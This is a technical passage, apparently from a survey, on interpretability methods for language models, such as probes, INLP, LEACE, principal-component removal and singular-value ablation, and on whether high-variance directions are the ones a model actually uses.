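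### More correct answers in the wrong language

The probe tests used stored activations, so no later layer processed the edited versions. To test how such edits affect answers, Punglia and colleagues used a method from *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the idea that language-specific variation interferes with reasoning. The method weakens the language directions in the middle layers, then restores or strengthens them near the output, where the model needs them to write in the right language. Zhao and colleagues reported gains in ten models. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MGSM rose from 69.82% to 70.76%, and the share of answers in the question's language rose from 79.75% to 84.44%.

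*Beyond Accuracy* reports 37 versions of this edit on Qwen2.5-7B, with different generation settings and one fixed schedule for all languages. The edits acted on every prompt token and stopped before the model began to write. The version with the highest accuracy changed ten mean-based directions, and the version with the most answers that were both correct and in the right language changed only one:

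| Edit | Correct | In the question's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-direction edit improved accuracy, but it caused nearly a fifth of the answers to come out in another language, and the share that met both requirements fell by almost nine points.

Neither edit fully removed its target at any single layer. The one-direction edit reduced the coordinate by 30% at each of layers 10 to 19 and increased it by 30% at each of layers 20 to 27. The combined effect could still be large, because ten such reductions would leave less than 3% of the original coordinate if neighbouring layers shared the same direction and added nothing along it.

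The gain from the one-direction edit is 1.60 points, or about 44 of 2,750 answers. It was the best of 37 results on the same questions, and only three of the 37 beat the intact model on the joint score, so the gain needs confirmation on new questions. The intact model also reached the limit of 512 tokens per answer in 79% of its Telugu answers and 37% of its Bengali ones. An edit that made the model switch to English, which needs fewer tokens for the same content, could raise accuracy just by letting more answers finish.

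A separate control changed only the prompt, not the activations. The question stayed in its original language, while the eight worked examples before it and the cue for the answer were in English or Chinese. Across nine other languages, the English version raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.78 points and the Chinese version by 3.42. Most answers also changed language, so the joint score fell by 40 and 58 points respectively. Changing the prompt can therefore raise accuracy by a similar amount to the activation edits without removing any language directions, so the edits' accuracy gain alone is poor evidence that those directions were interfering with reasoning.

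GLM-Z1's joint score was 70.4% with the original prompt and 14.7% with English examples. Keeping the English examples and adding a sentence that asked for an answer in the question's language raised the score to 72.5%. In a second run with a different random seed, the three scores were 73.8%, 15.5% and 72.0%.

### Erasing a labelled property

Retrained probes were originally part of the removal procedure itself. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to delete a known property, such as gender, from word vectors. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what is left, repeating this until the new classifier does no better than guessing. One round is rarely enough because several directions may each carry part of the same information.

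After 35 rounds of INLP, the accuracy of a linear classifier at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%, so INLP had removed only the gender information that a linear classifier could use. Ravfogel and colleagues also found that linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she".

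*Amnesic Probing* used INLP to test whether the language model BERT depends on properties such as part of speech when it predicts words. In the main version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before anything was removed. Removing information about 12 broad parts of speech lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 89.7%. A probe could also detect where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, but removing that information raised word prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the property's importance to word prediction was 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase result shows that BERT's final prediction need not depend on a property that a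 probe can detect.

These results depend on INLP removing the chosen property and little else. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a trained probe gives weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour the chosen property. If plural sentences tend to be longer, for example, a probe for grammatical number may partly rely on sentence length, and removing its direction removes some information about both. These side effects add up over INLP's many rounds.

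Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with two more targeted methods. Mean projection, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced, needs no classifier. For each value of the property, it takes the average activation, subtracts the average of all the others, and removes the resulting direction. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the result for an equal number of random directions in brackets:

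| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For grammatical relations, INLP used 779 directions, more than the 768 coordinates of a BERT activation. Many overlapped, but together they removed 629 of the test sample's 739 independent dimensions. Removing that much would harm almost any ability, and random removal did even more harm. Mean projection and LEACE needed 41 directions, one for each type of relation.

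The random controls for the two newer methods are less convincing because they changed the activations less than the methods themselves did. For grammatical relations, the average cosine similarity between original and edited activations was 0.83 after mean projection and 0.97 after random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran a second check without this weakness. They added the correct labels back to the edited activations and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 96.8% after mean projection but only 87.1% after INLP, so INLP had evidently destroyed other useful information as well. This doesn't prove that BERT originally used grammatical relations, because a retrained output layer may learn to use labels that the original layer ignored.

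A few extreme activations can shift the class averages that mean projection relies on, so the massive activations in these models could turn the removed direction away from the property. The results also come from single runs on one model.

### What has to be equal for a linear probe to fail

*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for linear erasure. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The method makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

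h′ = h − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, m is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together.

For example, let δ be (1, 1), and let the two coordinates be uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1. Suppose an activation deviates from the mean by (10, 0), which is one standard deviation in the first coordinate. Mean projection subtracts (5, 5) and leaves (5, −5), so the second coordinate is five standard deviations from its mean. LEACE accounts for the first coordinate's large variance, which makes a deviation of 10 normal and only weak evidence of the class. It subtracts about (0.1, 0.1), leaving (9.9, −0.1). Both methods make the class averages equal, but LEACE creates fewer unusual activations that later layers might process incorrectly.

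Removing principal components carries no such guarantee, because they are computed without the labels. Top-K removal changes the difference between two class averages from δ to δ − V_K V_Kᵀ δ, which is zero only if the whole difference lies in the span of the removed components. Even a small remainder can be enough for a probe to tell the classes apart. Suppose the average activations for French and English prompts differ by (10, 1), and PC1 is the first coordinate. Removing PC1 deletes 99% of the squared distance between the averages. But if the second coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each language, a retrained probe can still classify 99.4% of prompts correctly.

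Using labels doesn't guarantee erasure on new texts either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, removing all ten mean-based directions gives the eleven languages identical averages on the MATH activations used to compute those directions. By the theorem, no linear probe could beat guessing on those activations. But retrained probes identified the languages perfectly on MGSM, so the language averages must differ along partly different directions in the two datasets. A claim that an edit has erased something therefore needs to be tested on the prompts used for generation.

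In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) suggest replacing a property with its opposite instead of deleting it. They scored edits to grammatical number in BERT for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1. INLP, which deletes the property, scored 0.33, while a method that used the same classifiers to turn singular into plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00. But the probes used for scoring were trained only on unedited activations. No real sentence corresponds to activations with grammatical number deleted, so INLP's low score may partly reflect the probes' lack of training on such activations, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge.

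### Brackets: readable directions with little effect

In ordinary text, it is hard to know what information a model needs. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose a task where this is clear. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Two quantities describe the nesting: depth, which is the number of open brackets (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), and the distance between two brackets in the nested structure.

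Probes could predict both depth and distance to some extent on ordinary test sequences, with correlations of 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance between predicted and true values. But the distance probe's squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average, so calling distance "readable" overstates the result.

Removing the depth directions didn't lower accuracy at all in four models trained on harder versions of the task. For distance, Sharma and colleagues compared the directions that the probe used with random ones in a model with 64 coordinates. The figures are losses in accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners:

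| Directions removed | Distance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing the same number of random directions is usually too weak a control in a large model, but here it did much more harm than the targeted edit. On average, eight random directions hold an eighth of a 64-coordinate activation's squared deviation. The probe's directions may hold less, in which case the targeted edit was simply smaller. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes this problem in another model. Removing a probe's direction there had no measurable effect on behaviour, but it changed the relevant score difference, which had a standard deviation of 18 across test items, by only 0.11. The paper rightly draws no conclusion from such a weak edit.

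Sharma and colleagues also intervened in the attention computation. Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 1.4 points. They also mapped the probe's directions into the queries and keys, removed them there, and recomputed the attention weights. Attention to the matching bracket, normally about 0.98 or higher, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 directions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. So directions that seemed irrelevant in the residual stream had a large effect inside attention. A random control for this edit would help, since 32 directions are half of the available space.

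Where each edit acts partly reconciles the two results. The probes read the output of the second layer, which is the last, and the residual-stream removal seems to act there too. By then attention has already found the matching bracket, so deleting information that helped to find it comes too late to affect the search. The accuracy measure could also miss other uses of depth, such as predicting when a sequence can end. The experiment therefore shows that the final readout hardly depends on these directions to choose a closing bracket, but the model may still have used them earlier or for other purposes.

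Results from larger models also distinguish what a probe can read from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many learned features and ranked them by their importance to a probe and to the model's output. Ablating features important to both changed the output much more often than ablating an equal number that mattered only to the probe. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested the hypothesis that a readable direction, which marked whether a name had already appeared, was causing a model's poor choices. Removing that direction made the choices steadily worse, while removing random directions changed little. The model's choices did depend on the direction, but it was improving them.

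### Editing at a single site

If removing components at layer 12 doesn't change the text, the model may already have used the information in earlier layers, or later layers may have recovered it. *Amnesic Probing* measured this recovery by removing information about broad part-of-speech categories at one layer of BERT and training new probes on the layers after it. When the edit was in one of the first seven layers, the new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than probes on the intact model. When the edit was in a later layer, they were 17 to 46 points less accurate.

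Models can also perform the same task using different layers. Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of a small model on subject–verb agreement, changing only the random seed. Blocking one connection in the second layer reduced three of them to chance performance. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and the model failed only when both layers were blocked.

*LEACE* includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which removes a property at every layer. It fits a removal at the first layer, runs the next layer on the edited activations, fits a new removal there, and repeats this through the last layer. Each removal therefore matches the activations it acts on, whereas removals fitted to the intact model's activations might not. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random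 directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher using it would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

A repeat of the Llama-2 experiment could combine the two tests. The researcher would label each prompt by whether the intact model's answer opens with a stock phrase, remove the components at layer 12, and train a new probe on the edited run's activations at each layer from 12 to 32. If the layer 12 probe still predicts the label on held-out prompts, the removal didn't erase the information. If that probe fails but the edited run's answers open as before, the information must have returned by layer 32, because the final activation determines the first token. The first layer where a new probe succeeds then shows roughly where the information returned.

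## Whether high-variance components matter most

Top-K removal starts with the components that have the most variance, on the assumption that these matter most to the model's answers. Controls for damage and compensation don't test this assumption. They may confirm that removing three leading components has a specific effect even if components ranked hundreds of places lower matter more.

How much a component matters depends on its variance and on how strongly later layers respond to it. Suppose a researcher replaces one coordinate with its mean and measures the KL divergence. It is smallest when nothing changes, so for small edits it grows with the square of the shift. The average squared shift is the component's variance, so

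average KL ≈ ½ × variance × sensitivity

where sensitivity measures how sharply the predictions respond to a shift of one unit. Removing a component with variance 100 and sensitivity 0.002 would cost about 0.1 nats, while removing one with variance 1 and sensitivity 0.4 would cost 0.2. Ranking components by variance is reliable only if their sensitivities are similar.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) also defines importance as variance times sensitivity. It tested the leading components of GPT-2 by keeping them and deleting everything else in blocks 3 to 8. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy in nats:

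| Components kept, of 768 | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |

For comparison, Delisle and Tan measured a loss for unedited GPT-2, on different texts, that corresponds to a perplexity of about 51. Deleting the last 0.1% of the variance therefore probably harmed the model. But massive activations inflate the total variance. If they supply 99% of it, the deleted 0.1% is a tenth of the variance among ordinary tokens.

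The paper reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform across GPT-2's dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But under its own formula, uniform sensitivity would make importance just as concentrated as variance. The perplexities are better evidence than this explanation, although the errors may have built up from block to block.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Researchers rarely know which properties a language model needs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks they had designed. One network received lists of 32 zeros and ones and answered two separate yes-or-no questions about each list. The easy question was whether one particular input was a one, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other inputs was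 odd. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new lists.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports how strongly the last hidden layer, just before the two outputs, represented each feature. The measure was the share of variance in the layer's activations that a linear regression on that feature alone could explain. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature only about 5%.

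Larger output weights can make up for a feature's lower variance. A feature with a tenth of the variance typically moves the activation about a third as far, so weights about three times as large would give it the same influence on its answer. This fits another of the 2024 results, in which shifting activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the hard answer on every test input without changing the easy answer. Reversing the hard answer also took a smaller shift than reversing the easy one.

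The first two principal components reflected only the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two in one network, its answers about the easy feature stayed perfect. Its answers about the hard feature were no better than chance until they kept at least four components. When they removed the leading components instead, the answers about the easy feature failed first. A researcher using top-K removal with a small K would see only those answers fail, and might conclude that the layer had nothing to do with the hard feature.

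Adding more easy features moved the hard feature further down the ranking of components, from third with one easy feature to sixth with four. A language model has many more features, so a property it computes reliably could be far down the ranking.

Causal tests alone don't solve this problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use methods such as principal component analysis to choose what to test. Researchers may therefore confirm that every direction they test matters and still miss others that do. Ignoring variance wouldn't help either, because many low-variance directions are noise. In the small network, for example, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the two answers.

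### Why the hard feature has less variance

Part of the difference comes from learning order. The network learnt the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance along it kept growing while the network learnt the hard one. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance.

A feature's complexity also has a separate effect on variance, because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods have different intermediate steps, so the variance related to the feature may be spread over directions that don't match the final answer.

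To include these intermediate steps, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the full pattern of inputs relevant to the hard feature (16 possible patterns for four binary inputs). This alone left a large gap in variance between the features. When they also trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance.

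Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a property coded as 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.09 if it is present in 10% of cases and 0.25 if it is present in half. A property that is rare in a sample of prompts can likewise rank low by variance even if the model depends on it whenever it occurs.

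Transformers showed similar biases. In their decoders, features that the model had to output earlier generally explained more variance, and so did features with more possible values. For example, the identity of a noun explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

The easy feature did not always have more variance, however. With some training methods, dropout (randomly switching off part of the network during training) gave the hard feature slightly more variance. Some image networks represented shape most strongly even though they learnt colour more easily, but this reversed when the images contained other objects. A feature's variance therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, and a feature that ranks low in variance isn't necessarily complex.

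Chat models learn openings such as "Sure!" mainly during fine-tuning, after they have learnt most of what they know about language. If late learning reduces variance in the same way in Llama-2, we would expect the format to rank fairly low, but Liu and colleagues assigned it to the first component. Both could be true, because their sample contained only multiple-choice questions, which have much else in common. Computing the components of the same activations before and after fine-tuning would help.

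### Keeping only the leading directions of Llama-3

tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, ran the reverse of top-K removal on Llama-3-8B. While the model processed a short text, tailcalled recorded the updates that its layers added to the residual stream. A single decomposition of the updates from all 32 layers gave a ranked list of directions. The model then ran again with every layer's update restricted to the first n directions:

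output = input + P f(input)

where f is the layer's computation and P is the projection onto those directions. The remaining step was to find the n at which the text regained its original probability. The figures were 1,886 of 4,096 directions for a text on the meaning of life, 2,518 for a list of translations, 2,696 for a message congratulating a team and 3,329 for a text on relativity.

These figures seem to show that even a short text needs at least half of the model's dimensions, but the figure for the relativity text is higher than it should be. A run on the meaning-of-life prompt produced 2,272 recorded updates, one for each of 71 tokens at each of 32 layers. The relativity text has roughly 75 tokens, so its updates would span at most about 2,400 directions. Keeping all of those should have reproduced the original run, yet the model needed 3,329.

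tailcalled reported a coding error that probably explains this. The decomposition included only the updates from attention, but the projection seems to have restricted the updates from the feed-forward networks as well. Any directions beyond the span of the recorded updates would then be arbitrary outputs of the software. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many directions the model needs.

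The generated texts are more informative. Restricted to 1,886 directions and given the original prompt about the meaning of life, the model wrote "to find happy. We is the meaning of life." Without a prompt, the intact model mostly wrote mathematics questions, but the restricted one still wrote about being happy. With the directions for the relativity text, it also wrote a physics question without a prompt. With those for the other two texts, it wrote mostly fragments and repetitions of "the", so the topic survived in only some cases.

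When the updates were restricted further, to between about 300 and 1,500 directions, the layers' outputs became extremely large, so the model did not fail gradually. The outputs returned to normal only when more directions were restored. tailcalled suggests that the intact model suppresses this growth and that the projection disabled the mechanism. Low-variance directions might therefore matter because they keep other activations in their usual range. The poor text at n = 1,000 may result from activations outside that range, so it doesn't show that the missing directions held the text's content.

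Removing a single direction changed the text's probability by an amount loosely related to the direction's singular value, with clear exceptions. When the top directions were chosen by this measured effect rather than by singular value, the model needed more of them to reach a reasonable probability. The effect of removing a direction alone therefore seems to be a poor guide to its value when thousands of others are missing.

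tailcalled calls the work "kind of a null result", because the subspaces for different texts overlapped about as much as random ones would. That may partly be due to the arbitrary directions. Pooling the layers is another possible cause, since the same direction could have different roles at layers 5 and 25. The experiments also used only one model. They give some reason to doubt that a few leading directions are enough, but they don't show how importance is distributed within any single layer.

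### Why singular vectors of weights are different

Researchers also apply singular value decomposition to a model's weight matrices. Each right singular vector is an input direction, and its singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches inputs along that direction. Unlike the variance along a principal component, this factor doesn't depend on the input text.

Suppose a matrix scales one direction by 10 and another by 1, while the activations have standard deviations of 0.1 along the first and 5 along the second. The outputs then have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The second direction contributes more to the variation in the output despite its smaller singular value, and it is also the first principal component of the inputs.

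In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of trained weight matrices with the range that random matrix theory predicts for large, untrained ones. Values outside this range suggest that training has changed the corresponding directions. They found such values at both ends of the spectrum in some feed-forward matrices, and the corresponding singular vectors aligned unusually well with principal components of the activations.

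Researchers divided the singular values of Pythia-410M into ten equal groups by size and deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest 10% always raised perplexity considerably. In the query, key and value matrices, smaller values generally mattered less. But in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest 10% did more harm than deleting groups from the middle, possibly because training can also make a singular value small, which shrinks one direction and gives the others more relative weight.

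Fine-tuning made BERT's small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues deleted the smallest 10% of singular values from its weight matrices, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell sharply if they had already fine-tuned it for that task, but hardly changed if they fine-tuned it afterwards. If the same is true of chat models, some of their trained habits may depend on small singular values, but we still would not know the variance of the activations involved.

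### A large direction that didn't distinguish the cases

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) give an example of a large singular value that contributed almost nothing to a decision. They studied how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she" after sentences about a named man or woman. They decomposed each attention head's matrices and trained a mask, which assigned each singular direction a number between 0 and 1. Where that number was low, they replaced the direction's contribution with the one from a sentence that called for the other answer. The training favoured masks that kept few directions but preserved the model's predictions.

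Two directions from the heads' output matrices show why size was a poor guide:

| | Layer 11, head 7 | Layer 10, head 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 22.07 | 9.15 |
| Average coefficient, "he" sentences | 0.755 | −0.273 |
| Average coefficient, "she" sentences | 0.774 | 0.652 |
| Learnt mask | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

Both directions favour words such as "her" and "herself". Each one separates the two kinds of sentence by its singular value times the difference between the coefficients. This product is 0.4 for the first direction and 8.5 for the second, so the second has about twenty times the effect on the choice, despite its smaller singular value.

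The first direction still adds a large, nearly constant push towards feminine words in both kinds of sentence. Setting it to zero could therefore change the pronoun, even though the direction hardly distinguishes the two kinds. The mask left this push in place because it replaced the original value with one that was almost the same.

Centred principal components exclude a constant push of this kind, but a component may still vary widely between prompts without affecting which option the model chooses. The example comes from a small model and a simple task, but the calculation applies to any decision. A direction matters to the extent that its contribution differs between the cases being compared.

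### Removing the top component from each sentence

A text classifier can perform well without the leading component of its activations. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, removed this component to make classifiers harder to mislead by swapping words or letters. They computed it separately for each sentence from the final-layer vectors of its tokens, whereas top-K removal deletes the same directions for all prompts. Their formula doesn't subtract the mean, so the deleted direction may be close to the average of the sentence's token vectors.

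In BERT, they combined this removal with a new way of merging the token vectors into one. On film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, the two changes had the following effects. The last column gives accuracy when a program called TextFooler replaced important words with similar ones:

| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 6.3% |
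| Removal only | 91.7% | 10.3% |
| New merging step only | 92.0% | 16.1% |
| Both | 90.9% | 30.4% |

Removal alone lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but it gave only a small part of the improvement under attack. The experiments computed the component with a fast randomized approximation, which gave 30.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 24.5% for an exact decomposition. Across six classification tasks, the complete method reduced ordinary accuracy by 0 to 3.5 points.

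Wang and colleagues also removed more than one component in a small version of Qwen2.5. Accuracy was 93.5% with no removal, 91.4% without the first component, 91.2% without the top three and 87.6% without the top five. Under the same attack, accuracy was 5.7%, 9.1%, 13.2% and 13.7%, respectively. Removing the fourth and fifth components lowered accuracy much more than removing the second and third, and added little protection.

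Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier with the top components removed, so it could learn to use other directions. They removed the components after the last layer, and the classifier had to choose a label rather than write text. Other directions can therefore hold enough information for these tasks, but an already trained language model may still need its top components, because it has had no chance to adapt to their removal.

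### Removing components from both ends

A researcher can test whether variance predicts importance by removing components from the bottom of the spectrum as well as the top, at the same layer and token positions each time:

1. Compute the mean and components on one set of texts, then measure each component's variance on new texts. Small samples greatly underestimate the variance at the bottom of the spectrum.
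2. Remove each of the first twenty or so components separately. Further down, remove bands of components, since a single one may have too small an effect to measure.
3. Remove components cumulatively from the top (1, then 1–2, then 1–3) and from the bottom (the last 500, then the last 1,000, and so on).
4. For each edit, measure the KL divergence on fixed texts, the changes in greedily decoded answers, and the displacement.

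Displacement, as a fraction of the activations' usual distance from the mean, is

displacement = √(average ‖h′ − h‖² / average ‖h − m‖²)

The square of the displacement is the share of the variance removed. If all directions were equally sensitive, KL divergence would be proportional to that share for small edits, and a log-log plot of KL divergence against displacement would be a straight line with a slope of 2. Components above this line matter more than their variance suggests.

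For example, an experiment might give these results:

| Components removed | Share of variance | KL divergence | KL per 1% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 2–3 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 1–3 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.015 |
| 2,001–4,096 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.050 |

Removing the second and third components together has a larger effect than removing the first, even though together they have half as much variance. Removing the bottom half of the spectrum has the smallest total effect but the largest effect per unit of variance, ten times that of the first component. A researcher can check this comparison by removing only 22% of the first component, which displaces the activations about as much as removing the bottom half does. The first component has 40% of the variance, and 0.22² × 40% is about 2%, the bottom half's share.

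The table also shows why both single and cumulative removals are necessary. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so small effects should roughly add up. The separate effects add up to 0.50, but removing all three components together gives 0.90. Either the components can partly replace one another, or the larger edit causes extra damage by making the activations unusual. Repeating all three removals at half strength would help distinguish these explanations, because damage from unusual activations should shrink faster than the edit does.

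Average KL divergence can still miss a feature that matters only for a few difficult questions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann mention earlier work in which keeping only the top components of a transformer's keys and queries preserved its behaviour on ordinary tests but not on harder ones. The test texts therefore need to include difficult cases, and each behaviour needs its own plot. For the Llama-2 experiment, one plot could show how often the stock opening disappears, and another how often the chosen option changes on questions that need several steps. If the opening depends on the top components and the chosen option on much lower ones, removing only the top ten would not identify many of the components the model uses for reasoning.
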